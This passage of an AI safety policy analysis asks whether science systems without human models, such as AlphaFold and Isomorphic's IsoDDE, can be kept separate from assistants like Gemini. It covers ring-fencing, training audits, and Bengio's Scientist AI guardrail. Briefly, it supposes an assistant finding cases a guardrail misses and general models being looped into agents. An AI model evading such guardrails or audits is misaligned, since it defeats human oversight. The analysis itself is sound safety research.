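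Methods have also passed from language research to science, as with AlphaFold 2's fill-in exercise. A search method or a training exercise contains no knowledge of people, so a restricted system can use it freely. The exception is a method that needs human judgement. Assistant teams often show people two answers, ask which is better and train the model on their choices. A researcher who had done this for years might try it on a science problem that had no clear score, and the science system would then start learning what people like. That is conjecture too, but it is the most plausible way for a transferred method to damage the restriction.

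Staff who move from assistants to science could also change how science systems are judged. The AlphaFold team could test its predictions against structures that laboratories had kept secret until the contest ended. Assistant developers have to rely more on ratings, because a user's question often has no single correct answer. If they brought that habit to a science team, they might accept a system because experts found its answers convincing. It isn't known whether this has happened at DeepMind.

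A DeepMind researcher who works on both sides may be able to open Gemini's weights and its users' data as well as the science team's files. Starting from those weights could save that person months of work when a deadline is approaching. Outsiders can't tell how easy this would be because they can't see who has access to what. A company that took the restriction seriously would remove a researcher's access to one side when they moved to the other, and would record any transfer of weights or data between the two.

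Career incentives probably matter more than any of these habits, because they affect everyone, including people who never change teams. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai lists Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools, but doesn't mention the science systems separately. In the same announcement, Hassabis calls DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google", though he also praises its scientific research. An ambitious researcher could reasonably conclude that work on Gemini, or at least work built on it, is more likely to be noticed.

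The announcement is documented, but its effect on researchers' choices is not. If the incentive works this way, it would push a team towards fine-tuning Gemini even where training from scratch would work. Teams could abandon the restriction without anyone deciding to, because each would choose the approach that was quicker and better for its members' careers.

### Which channels matter most

The table ranks these channels by how far each weakens the restriction, starting with the most serious.

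| Channel | What it adds about people | Evidence at Google | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general agent that operates the science system | A full human model, between the system and the scientist | Documented | Using the science system directly |
| User feedback as a training signal | What users approve of | Conjecture | Training only on measurements and calculations |
| Shared text and logs | Anything from faint traces to a great deal | Conjecture | Allowing only listed types of data |
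| Staff | Nothing directly, but they control the other channels | Moves documented, effects on the restriction conjectural | Access limits and written rules |
| Code from a general model | Nothing, unless it changes the training data | Documented | Reviewing the code |
| Chips and training software | Nothing | Documented | No need to close it |
| Faster computing for Gemini | Nothing, since the benefit goes to the assistant | Documented | No need to close it |

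The order of the top two is debatable. The agent comes first because it brings in far more knowledge of people than ratings would, and scientists already use agents this way. But a scientist who distrusts the agent can still consult AlphaFold directly. If Google trained AlphaFold on its users' approval, a model of humans would be in the weights, and consulting AlphaFold directly would no longer help.

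## Moving the science into a separate company

Alphabet could protect its restricted science systems with a ring-fence, a legal, financial or technical barrier that separates one part of a company from the rest. Separate funding would stop executives from spending the science budget on Gemini, and separate weights and data would stop researchers from starting with Gemini's to save time.

Alphabet has already moved some of its science into a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs using methods that grew out of AlphaFold. Alphabet founded it in February 2021, and Hassabis has been its chief executive from the start. Isomorphic shows how well a separate company can protect a science budget and how much it may still share with its parent, although Alphabet didn't set it up to keep AI from learning about people.

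### Who has paid for Isomorphic

At first, Alphabet alone funded Isomorphic Labs. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reports that the company's UK accounts showed losses of £17 million in 2022 and £60 million in 2023. Research spending had risen from £12 million to £49 million and staff from 43 to 71, while the company had no turnover. In August 2024 a holding company owned by Alphabet put in another £182 million.

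Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a summary of public company records, shows that the company's net assets rose by £110 million in 2024. If the whole £182 million went in as share capital and only losses offset it, Isomorphic lost about £72 million that year. By then, two drug companies had begun paying it to help find new molecules. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, which together would cover roughly a year of losses at that rate. They could pay up to $2.9 billion more if the projects reach agreed milestones.

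Isomorphic had no outside investors until March 2025, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. It then raised money three times in 20 months.

| Date | Amount | Led by | Alphabet's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | £182 million | Alphabet's holding company | All of it |
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet and its venture fund GV invested |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV and its growth fund CapitalG invested |
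| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Alphabet, GV and CapitalG invested |

The three later rounds total $7.7 billion, and BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* calls the last one the industry's largest private fundraising. Some of the $7.7 billion came from Alphabet. In the November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentions "continued significant investment from Alphabet" without giving an amount, so outside investors' share is unknown.

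Isomorphic's November investors probably bought a small part of the company. Isomorphic won't disclose its valuation, but NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* cites an earlier report of about $50 billion. At that price, they received about a tenth of the company between them.

Even so, Isomorphic is the best evidence so far that a separate company can protect a science budget. It raised $7.1 billion in the same year that DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Alphabet would find it much harder to do the winner-picking Stein described with money that Thrive and Sequoia invested in a drug company, because the investors would object, and probably sue, if Alphabet spent it on Gemini.

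Those investors, however, are funding drug development. Greenoaks' founder praised Isomorphic for predicting "complex biological behaviors with remarkable accuracy". According to NDTV, a Sequoia partner said his firm was confident that Isomorphic would reach clinical trials, because its models improve predictably with more computing power and data. No investor mentions keeping knowledge of people out of the models in the published statements. If a general language model would bring a drug to market a year sooner, the investors would presumably want Isomorphic to use one.

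Investors' money also depends on results that Isomorphic doesn't have yet. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that in January Hassabis moved the expected start of the first clinical trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. In November he declined to give a new date and said there would be more to announce in 2027. Regulators have never approved a drug designed by AI. If Isomorphic's first few drugs fail in clinical trials, its investors may be less patient than Alphabet was between 2021 and 2024.

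Few other restricted systems could raise money this way. GNoME's crystals might attract battery companies, but a free weather forecast or a database of protein structures has no obvious buyer. The sums are also far larger than such projects need. At OpenAI's London rates, $7.7 billion would pay a 20-person science team for more than a century.

### What Isomorphic still shares with Google

Hassabis ran both DeepMind and Isomorphic from 2021 until August 2026. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reports that he worked on Isomorphic in a "second workday" that began around 10 p.m. He is now DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still runs Isomorphic, and Nolan reports that he plans to spend more time there.

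Much of Isomorphic's senior staff came from DeepMind. Max Jaderberg, its president, worked there until Hassabis invited him to join the founding team, as he recalls in an interview with Isomorphic Labs (2025). The two companies also developed AlphaFold 3 together, and Isomorphic's current drug-design system, IsoDDE, builds on that work.

Isomorphic also relies on Google for computing. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, some AI companies worried about their supply of chips. Hassabis said Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines" and called its closeness to Google's cloud an advantage. A company that depends on its parent for computing cannot easily refuse the parent's requests.

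Company records in December 2025 listed Alphabet as the legal controller of the UK company, Isomorphic Labs Limited. It had a single shareholder, so the outside investors presumably hold their shares in a company above it in the ownership chain. The Companies House register entry, *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED*, names two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. According to Endole, Yi is also a director of DeepMind's holding company, and Bohan sits on the board of Fitbit Limited, part of a Google-owned business. Nobody on the Isomorphic board comes from outside the group, although the important decisions may well be made elsewhere.

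The Daily Upside's *AI Drug Designer Isomorphic Details Lofty Plans for $2.1B in New Funding* reports that Hassabis told Bloomberg a full spin-off of Isomorphic from Alphabet was "definitely" possible. A spin-off would end Alphabet's control, but it wouldn't keep Isomorphic's systems restricted. An independent Isomorphic could buy access to Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, and its new owners would have no more reason to forbid this than its current owners do.

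### Whether IsoDDE is restricted

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. AlphaFold 3 predicts what the protein and the drug look like together. A drug designer also needs to know how tightly the two will bind and how the drug will behave in the body.

IsoDDE is a set of models that covers more of this work. Isomorphic Labs says on its website that IsoDDE predicts how strongly a small molecule binds, and can use a protein's amino acid sequence alone to find pockets where a drug might attach, including some that stay closed until the right molecule opens them. On the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed the small molecule accurately about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic reported these results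 itself, and nobody outside the company has replicated them.

The models that make these predictions look restricted, because they take in sequences and molecules and return structures and binding strengths. Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* describes a loop in which IsoDDE generates designs, predicts their properties and refines them before scientists choose what to make. It calls the models predictive and generative, and doesn't mention a language model.

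It is unclear what runs the loop. In the November announcement, Isomorphic says it combines the simulation models with "proprietary agents" that "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems", but "agent" could mean either of two quite different things here.

One kind of agent learns by trial and error which changes to a molecule improve its score from the simulation models, much as AlphaChip learns to arrange the parts of a chip. It needs no language and could be fully restricted. The other kind is a language model that reads papers, plans the work and calls the simulation models as tools. It would have a human model, as Gemini does when it looks up a structure in AlphaFold's database.

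Some evidence points to trial and error. Jaderberg became known at DeepMind for programs that learned to play games this way, and in Isomorphic Labs' *The Quest to ‘Solve All Disease’ with AI* (2025) he talks about agents that learn to search for molecules. In October 2026 he published an essay on the company's first five years. 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, summarises it. According to the report, a scientist specifies the target protein and the properties the drug should have, such as solubility. A "design agent" then searches for two to four days, trying widely different molecules at first and later concentrating on the promising ones. It looks for designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. A program can do all of this without being able to process English.

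But according to the same report, IsoDDE includes "frontier reasoning models", a phrase AI companies normally use for large language models that work through a problem before they answer. Air Street Press' *From move 37 to drug design*, written by an investor, also paraphrases Jaderberg as calling Isomorphic's models reasoning agents. Both accounts are second-hand, and companies use the word "reasoning" loosely.

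Public documents neither confirm nor rule out that a general language model underlies the agents. The wording of the recent announcements makes it somewhat more likely than not that a language model is involved somewhere. The word "proprietary" doesn't resolve the question, since a company could fine-tune someone else's base model and still call the result its own.

Outsiders can't check, because Isomorphic is more secretive than DeepMind was. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 openly and released AlphaFold 3's code with restrictions, but IsoDDE is closed. Its technical report gives little detail about its design or training, according to Clinical Laboratory International, and rival developers have had to guess how it works. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop a competing program called Boltz-2, told Callaway (2026) that he didn't think private data was essential to IsoDDE's results. If even specialists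 have to infer what IsoDDE learned from, outsiders would have to trust any assurance that it had learned nothing about people.

Letting a language model run the search would be less worrying here than in many other fields, because chemists still have to make and test the molecules. However, the model could influence which ones they choose.

The pressure to model people will probably grow as Isomorphic gets closer to selling drugs. It plans to spend some of the new money on "AI-first" systems for clinical development. Running a trial means finding patients, persuading them to keep taking the drug and convincing regulators that it works. A system that could model people would do all of this better. Isomorphic also works with UK Biobank, a research database with volunteers' genetic data and their answers to questions about mood and habits. Isomorphic hasn't said which records it uses or what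 its AI will do in trials.

### DeepMind Health

DeepMind has promised separation from Google before. In 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, to build Streams, an app that would warn doctors when a patient's kidneys were failing. The hospitals gave it access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. After journalists revealed the scale of the agreement in 2016, DeepMind said it operated independently of Google and would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services.

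DeepMind also appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, who could inspect its health work and publish what they found. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in the way it supplied patient records to DeepMind. In June 2018 the reviewers urged DeepMind to make its health unit's separation from Alphabet hard to reverse, so that its commitments would last.

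Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. The review panel ended. Critics accused DeepMind of breaking its word. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that none of it would move without their consent.

There is no public evidence that Google linked the records to its users' accounts, so DeepMind may have kept its promise in the narrowest sense. But patients had also heard that DeepMind operated independently of Google, which stopped being true when Alphabet reorganised. The reviewers couldn't prevent the change because DeepMind had appointed them and could dissolve the panel.

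The hospitals were in a much stronger position because they had contracts and data protection law made them responsible for the records. Google therefore needed each hospital's agreement before it could take over. Most signed new contracts in 2019, but a hospital trust in Yeovil, in south-west England, did not.

### DeepMind's bid for legal independence

DeepMind's founders wanted a much stronger separation between the whole laboratory and Google. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy. Among other ideas, they proposed a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. Google turned them down, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

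DeepMind had little to bargain with. In 2019 it made a heavy loss, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. If DeepMind had separated, Google would have given up control of a laboratory it had paid for and hoped to profit from.

DeepMind was independent in practice for a while anyway. Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we’re at the foothills of the singularity* describes it as working separately within Google for years, until the AI race gave it a central role in the company's products. Google had allowed this independence and could withdraw it without breaking any agreement, as it did with the 2023 merger.

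Alphabet set up Isomorphic as a separate company two months before it ended DeepMind's hopes of becoming one. It may have treated them differently because Google needed its main AI laboratory but could do without a drug-design company. If so, a parent company will be most willing to ring-fence narrow scientific work that its assistant doesn't need. Google would be less willing to give up access to a restricted system that could reason about science in general, because that system would be much more useful to it.

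### How the UK separates its banks

British law requires a barrier inside the largest banking groups that the parent company can't remove at will. After the government rescued several banks in the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament passed a law to protect ordinary deposits from losses on riskier business. Since January 2019 the largest banks have had to keep the accounts of individuals and small businesses in a separate company, called a ring-fenced bank. The same group may own an investment bank, but the ring-fenced bank can't do most kinds of trading.

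The ring-fenced bank can still deal with the rest of its group, as long as it does so on the terms it would give an unrelated company. It also needs its own board, and no more than a third of the directors may be employees or directors of group companies outside the ring-fence. Isomorphic's UK company would fail that test, because both its directors sit on the boards of other Alphabet companies.

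Ring-fencing rules let a banking group put its computers and support staff into a services company that works for both sides, provided the ring-fenced bank could keep operating if the investment bank failed. A hybrid developer could put its chips into a similar company and keep most of the saving from sharing them.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, enforces the ring-fence. It can demand information, fine a bank, or order a report from an outside expert at the bank's expense. If a group's conduct threatens the ring-fence, the regulator can make the group split up completely, with the Treasury's consent. It can also relax some of the rules for a particular bank, but the bank's parent can't relax them itself.

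Even a legal barrier can weaken. In 2025 the UK government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion, and the heads of four large banks asked it to abolish ring-fencing. But they had to ask in public, and the head of Barclays publicly disagreed with them. By contrast, outsiders usually learn that Google has reorganised its laboratories after it has happened.

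The comparison with banks is imperfect because regulators can count deposits, but nobody can reliably measure how much knowledge about people a neural network contains. A bank failure can also cost taxpayers billions, which gave Parliament a strong reason to act. No law appears to require any company to keep its science systems from modelling people, and there is little sign that any government is considering one.

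### What an enforceable ring-fence would need

Nobody can directly measure an AI system's model of humans, so a ring-fence should control what goes into the science system. Every network would start from random weights, or from those of the science company's earlier networks, and would learn only from listed types of data. The rules would also have to forbid connecting a general model to the finished system, or at least require the company to sell the restricted part separately. Otherwise a developer could keep knowledge of people out of its simulation models while a connected agent supplied it.

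An outside auditor could check the training by repeating parts of it. The company would save a copy of the weights at regular intervals and record the data used in each interval. The auditor would pick some intervals at random, retrain the network from the copy saved at the start of each one using the recorded data, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

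If a company secretly used forbidden data in 20 of a training run's 1,000 intervals, an auditor who repeated 100 intervals chosen at random would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching it. For AlphaFold 3, this would cost about $37,000, a tenth of the price of the main training run. The auditor would also have to confirm that the first copy of the model was random and that the last is the one in use, since a company could show a clean training run and release a different model.

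The auditor needs more protection than DeepMind's health reviewers had. A regulator or an independent trust should appoint it, and the company should have no power to dismiss it or stop it from publishing.

The science company needs a budget that its parent can't take back. Isomorphic got one from investors, but a team with nothing to sell would need an endowment. Twenty researchers would cost £46 million a year at OpenAI's London rates. To cover that by spending 4% of its endowment each year, the team would need £1.15 billion, or about $1.5 billion. Alphabet spent that much on research and development every nine days in 2025. The endowment would support work on a narrow predictor indefinitely, but it wouldn't cover even one $2 billion training run for a general scientific reasoner.

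The hardest thing to arrange is a rule that the parent can't waive. A British company can write a restriction into its articles of association, the document that governs how it operates, and make that restriction unusually hard to change. But company law lets the shareholders remove any such restriction if they all agree, so a parent that is the only shareholder can remove it on its own.

The science company would therefore need at least one shareholder whom the parent doesn't control. An independent trust could hold a single special share that gave it no profits but let it block changes to the restriction. Contracts with outsiders could also help, as they did for the hospitals. A public archive might license its data on condition that nobody combined the resulting model with a general assistant, and could sue if the company broke the agreement.

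Isomorphic is known to have only one of these protections, its own budget. Its investors would probably resist the others, since a binding restriction would lower the value of their shares if general models turned out to be better at designing drugs. Alphabet would have similar doubts about restricting any science system that might improve Gemini. A developer that wants the barrier to last should therefore give the trust its share before building the science system, while nobody yet knows how much the restriction will cost.

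## Whether the restriction lowers risk when the same company sells an assistant

Even if a ring-fence worked perfectly and a hybrid developer's science systems had no model of humans, the company would still sell an assistant with a very good one, and the public would face nearly the same danger as before. The restriction makes the company safer only if the science systems do risky work that a general model would otherwise do.

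### Adding a safe system or replacing a dangerous one

In an invented example, a company's assistant has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, its restricted science system has a 0.1% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.94905, so the company's total risk is 5.095%, slightly more than if it sold only the assistant. Even if the science system had no risk, the total would still be 5%.

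If the science system takes over some of the assistant's dangerous work and the assistant's own risk falls to 4%, the total becomes 1 − 0.96 × 0.999, or 4.096%. All of the improvement comes from work that the assistant no longer does. The science system needs to take over only a little of that work to offset its own risk, since the total is back to 5% once the assistant's risk falls to about 4.905%.

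The answer also depends on what the company would have built instead. If it would have done the same science with an unrestricted system that carried a 1% risk, its total risk would have been 5.95%, so the restriction lowers the total by 0.855 percentage points. The company is still slightly more dangerous than it would be with no science programme.

| What the company runs | Assistant's risk | Science system's risk | Total |
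|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant only | 5% | None | 5% |
| Assistant and unrestricted science | 5% | 1% | 5.95% |
| Assistant and restricted science | 5% | 0.1% | 5.095% |
| Restricted science that takes over dangerous work | 4% | 0.1% | 4.096% |

Assuming that the two risks are independent barely affects the total. One careless security team could cause both systems to fail, but a 5% risk and a 0.1% risk combine to between 5% and 5.1% however they are related. A danger that arises only when the systems are used together, such as when a general agent uses the science system as a tool, matters much more. If that added an independent 1% risk to the 4.096% case, the total would rise to 5.055% and the gain would disappear.

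Garrabrant's argument for restricted systems depended from the start on their achieving something that made more dangerous AI unnecessary, or at least less urgent. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, he gave a "small but non-negligible probability" to the claim that systems without human models could save the world. A company racing to improve its own assistant is working against that outcome.

### Taking dangerous work away from the assistant

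Most of what an assistant does involves people, and a system that knows nothing about people can't do that work. The fall from 5% to 4% assumes that a fifth of the assistant's risk comes from work that a restricted system could do instead. For manipulation, the main worry behind the 2019 argument, that share is probably close to zero, because a system like AlphaFold can't do work such as customer service.

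The restriction is more likely to lower risk in hazardous science. An assistant that can plan virology experiments might help someone make a weapon, and anyone with an account can use it. The company could leave that knowledge out of the assistant and do the research with a narrow model that only vetted laboratories can use.

The narrow model could be dangerous too. Someone who wants to make a virus more infectious doesn't need a model that understands people. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data because of this danger. If the narrow model in the example carried a 1% risk instead of 0.1%, the total would be 4.96%, and moving the work would have gained the company almost nothing. The case for moving the work depends at least as much on controlling who can use the narrow model as on keeping human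 models out.

Some developers already do part of this. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it reported filtering hazardous biology out of their training text. That helps limit what a general model knows about a dangerous field, but a full substitution would also move the legitimate work in that field to a restricted system. OpenAI's biology product, GPT-Rosalind, doesn't appear to be such a system.

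Google comes close to substituting a restricted system for its general assistant by leaving protein structure prediction to AlphaFold. But it does so for performance, and Gemini's agents can still look up AlphaFold's predictions. In mathematics, Google did the reverse and replaced more restricted systems with Gemini for Olympiad problems.

These examples don't rule out that a developer has made the full substitution for safety, since a company could remove an ability from its assistant without announcing it. It could show this by testing the assistant on the same hazardous tasks before and after introducing the narrow model. The tests should let the assistant search the web and use its normal tools, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use facts they had never learned when the question included them. If the assistant did as well as before, the company would have added the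 narrow model without removing the ability from its assistant.

### Benefits outside the company

A hybrid developer could also reduce risk by influencing what others build. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested promoting some lines of research over others, so that advanced AI would be less likely to acquire human models by default. A famous success like AlphaFold probably attracts more researchers to an approach than any essay would.

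AlphaFold persuaded biologists that a narrow system could be useful, and several other groups built similar ones. It seems to have had much less influence on the assistant companies, whose newer science products mostly rely on general models.

The hybrid developer might also preserve the skill of building restricted systems, which could be useful if general AI later proved too dangerous to use. However, neither DeepMind nor Meta kept its protein team together. Published methods, which let outsiders rebuild AlphaFold 2, have probably done more than any one employer to preserve the skill.

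### Dependence on the assistant's growth

A science programme funded by an assistant gives the company another reason to sell more of the assistant. For narrow predictors, this adds little pressure. At Google Cloud's third-quarter margin of about 36%, covering the hypothetical science budget of $500 million a year takes $1.4 billion of revenue, or just over 1% of Cloud's sales at that quarter's rate. Even if all of those sales came from Gemini, and risk grew in proportion to sales, the assistant's 5% risk would rise only to about 5.06%.

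A restricted system for general scientific reasoning would create much more pressure to increase sales. To pay for a $2 billion training run from new sales, OpenAI would have had to sell at least 15% more in 2025, even if serving the extra customers cost nothing. If risk rises in proportion to sales, a 15% increase would raise a 5% risk to almost 5.8%. Even if substitution succeeds and lowers the assistant's risk to 4%, the company's total risk would pass 5% again after the assistant grew by only about 23%.

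These calculations show how strong the incentive could be, but not whether any company has acted on it. Alphabet would have ample reason to expand Gemini even without AlphaFold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes the race to build more powerful agents mainly to profit, national security and competition, all of which would remain if every science team closed.

The scientists' dependence on assistant revenue might matter more when somebody proposes slowing the assistant's development. Scientists whose budgets came from its sales would lose funding, so they might be less willing to support the proposal. Their silence would be a loss at DeepMind, where scientists are well placed to judge the dangers of Gemini. This is conjecture, and it applies less to Google than to a company without an advertising business.

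### Public credit from good science

Good science could also earn a company more trust than its assistant deserves. Google used AlphaFold's reputation to promote Gemini for Science, and that reputation may have helped it reach its agreement with the British government. Neither case shows that a government regulated Gemini more lightly because it admired AlphaFold.

The company's own staff may be the easiest people to convince that the restriction lowers risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that developers may overlook dangers because they want to think well of themselves. People who helped predict 200 million protein structures have better reason than most to think well of their employer too. This suggestion is based on general research into motivated reasoning, or finding reasons for what one already wants to believe, so it is weak evidence about any particular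 laboratory.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. If frightening claims about AI can help the companies that build it, admirable science presumably can too, but this argument doesn't show that it does. Researchers could test whether it does fairly cheaply by telling half of a large sample about AlphaFold, then asking everyone how strictly governments should regulate Gemini.

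### Aguirre's case for tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that narrow systems should replace the most general ones instead of being sold beside them. Aguirre is chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once, and he wants governments to stop developers from building them.

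Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI". *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on what to build instead, gives AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow system. Aguirre argues that biologists and chemists with powerful tools could achieve most of what people hope to get from AGI. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He still prefers to wait, because people could build AGI later if they learned to make it safe, but might not survive getting it wrong.

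Tool AI can contain a great deal of information about people. Aguirre hopes for loyal assistants that put their users' interests ahead of the provider's, and he counts personalised persuasion among the significant threats that would remain. He would also accept a general, capable system made of several tools if people could monitor how the parts worked together. Gemini with AlphaFold as a tool might therefore satisfy him if people kept control of it. Kumar and Garrabrant would still object that the combination contained a model of humans.

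Aguirre's plan would put legal pressure on the hybrid developer to make the substitution. Companies that built systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while narrow or passive systems would face lighter rules. A company could not offset its assistant's harms with good science. It would therefore have a financial reason to move work to narrower models.

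He also proposes initially capping the computing behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations. AlphaFold 3's main training run used at most about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, assuming its chips ran at full rated speed throughout. That is about one seven-thousandth of the cap, so the rule would leave plenty of room for narrow predictors.

Aguirre expects tools to support an enormous industry, because companies would improve small, specialised models instead of building ever larger ones. He also wants the US government to invest in AI for science. He doesn't estimate how much of this money would go to systems that know nothing about people, and those systems would still have fewer customers than tools that know about people. But his plan would allow a hybrid developer to sell a limited assistant and use the profit to pay for restricted science AI.

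The distinction between a tool and an agent may be hard to maintain, though, because anyone can turn a general question-answering model into something like an agent by acting on its answers and asking what to do next. This gets easier as models improve. By May 2026, Aguirre was calling for access limits and guardrails outside the model, as well as liability, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. AlphaFold needs much less of this protection because it can only output molecular structures.

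### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has proposed a Scientist AI that would have no goals but would still know about people. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely different answers are. It would learn to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, and it should be able to predict what a deceptive agent would do without becoming deceptive itself.

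Scientist AI needs that knowledge to act as a guardrail for other AI systems, one of its main intended uses. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action could cause harm and block it if the probability exceeded a set threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). If an agent proposed sending an email asking a pensioner to move her savings, the guardrail would have to judge whether the email would mislead her, which a restricted science system couldn't do.

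A guardrail could reduce a hybrid developer's risk far more than a restricted science system could. If it prevented 90% of the assistant's catastrophes, the assistant's risk would fall from 5% to 0.5%. The guardrail's own risk of 0.1% would bring the company's total to about 0.6%. The 90% is invented, and a very capable assistant might find the cases that the guardrail misses. The company might also feel safe enough to sell agents that were ten times as dangerous, which would raise the total back to about 5%.

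Scientist AI is also easier to misuse than a protein predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out its advice, report the result and ask again. Repeating this would turn it into an agent that understood people. Bengio and his colleagues want technical safeguards, security measures and laws to prevent this.

Bengio has raised money for restricted science AI without selling an assistant. He launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The donors included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and Aguirre's Future of Life Institute (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. A Gates Foundation grant later took the total above $35 million, and LawZero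 (2026) announced in July 2026 that Nvidia had donated computing resources.

Philanthropy is no longer LawZero's main prospect for funding. In September 2026 LawZero announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports pledges of C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The full amount would cover only about a tenth of the estimated $2 billion cost of training a flagship assistant, but it would support several narrow science teams for years. Governments will therefore sometimes pay for AI that is intended to be safer, which gives developers of restricted science AI an alternative to assistant revenue.

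Government money can also influence research. LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Governments are now set to provide most of its money, and Canadian and German ministers described the investment partly as a way to strengthen national control over AI. It is too early to tell whether this will affect what LawZero builds.

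LawZero's independence from assistant revenue also limits what it can do about assistants. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would decide whether to install its guardrail and, unless a law set the limit, how much risk it should let through.
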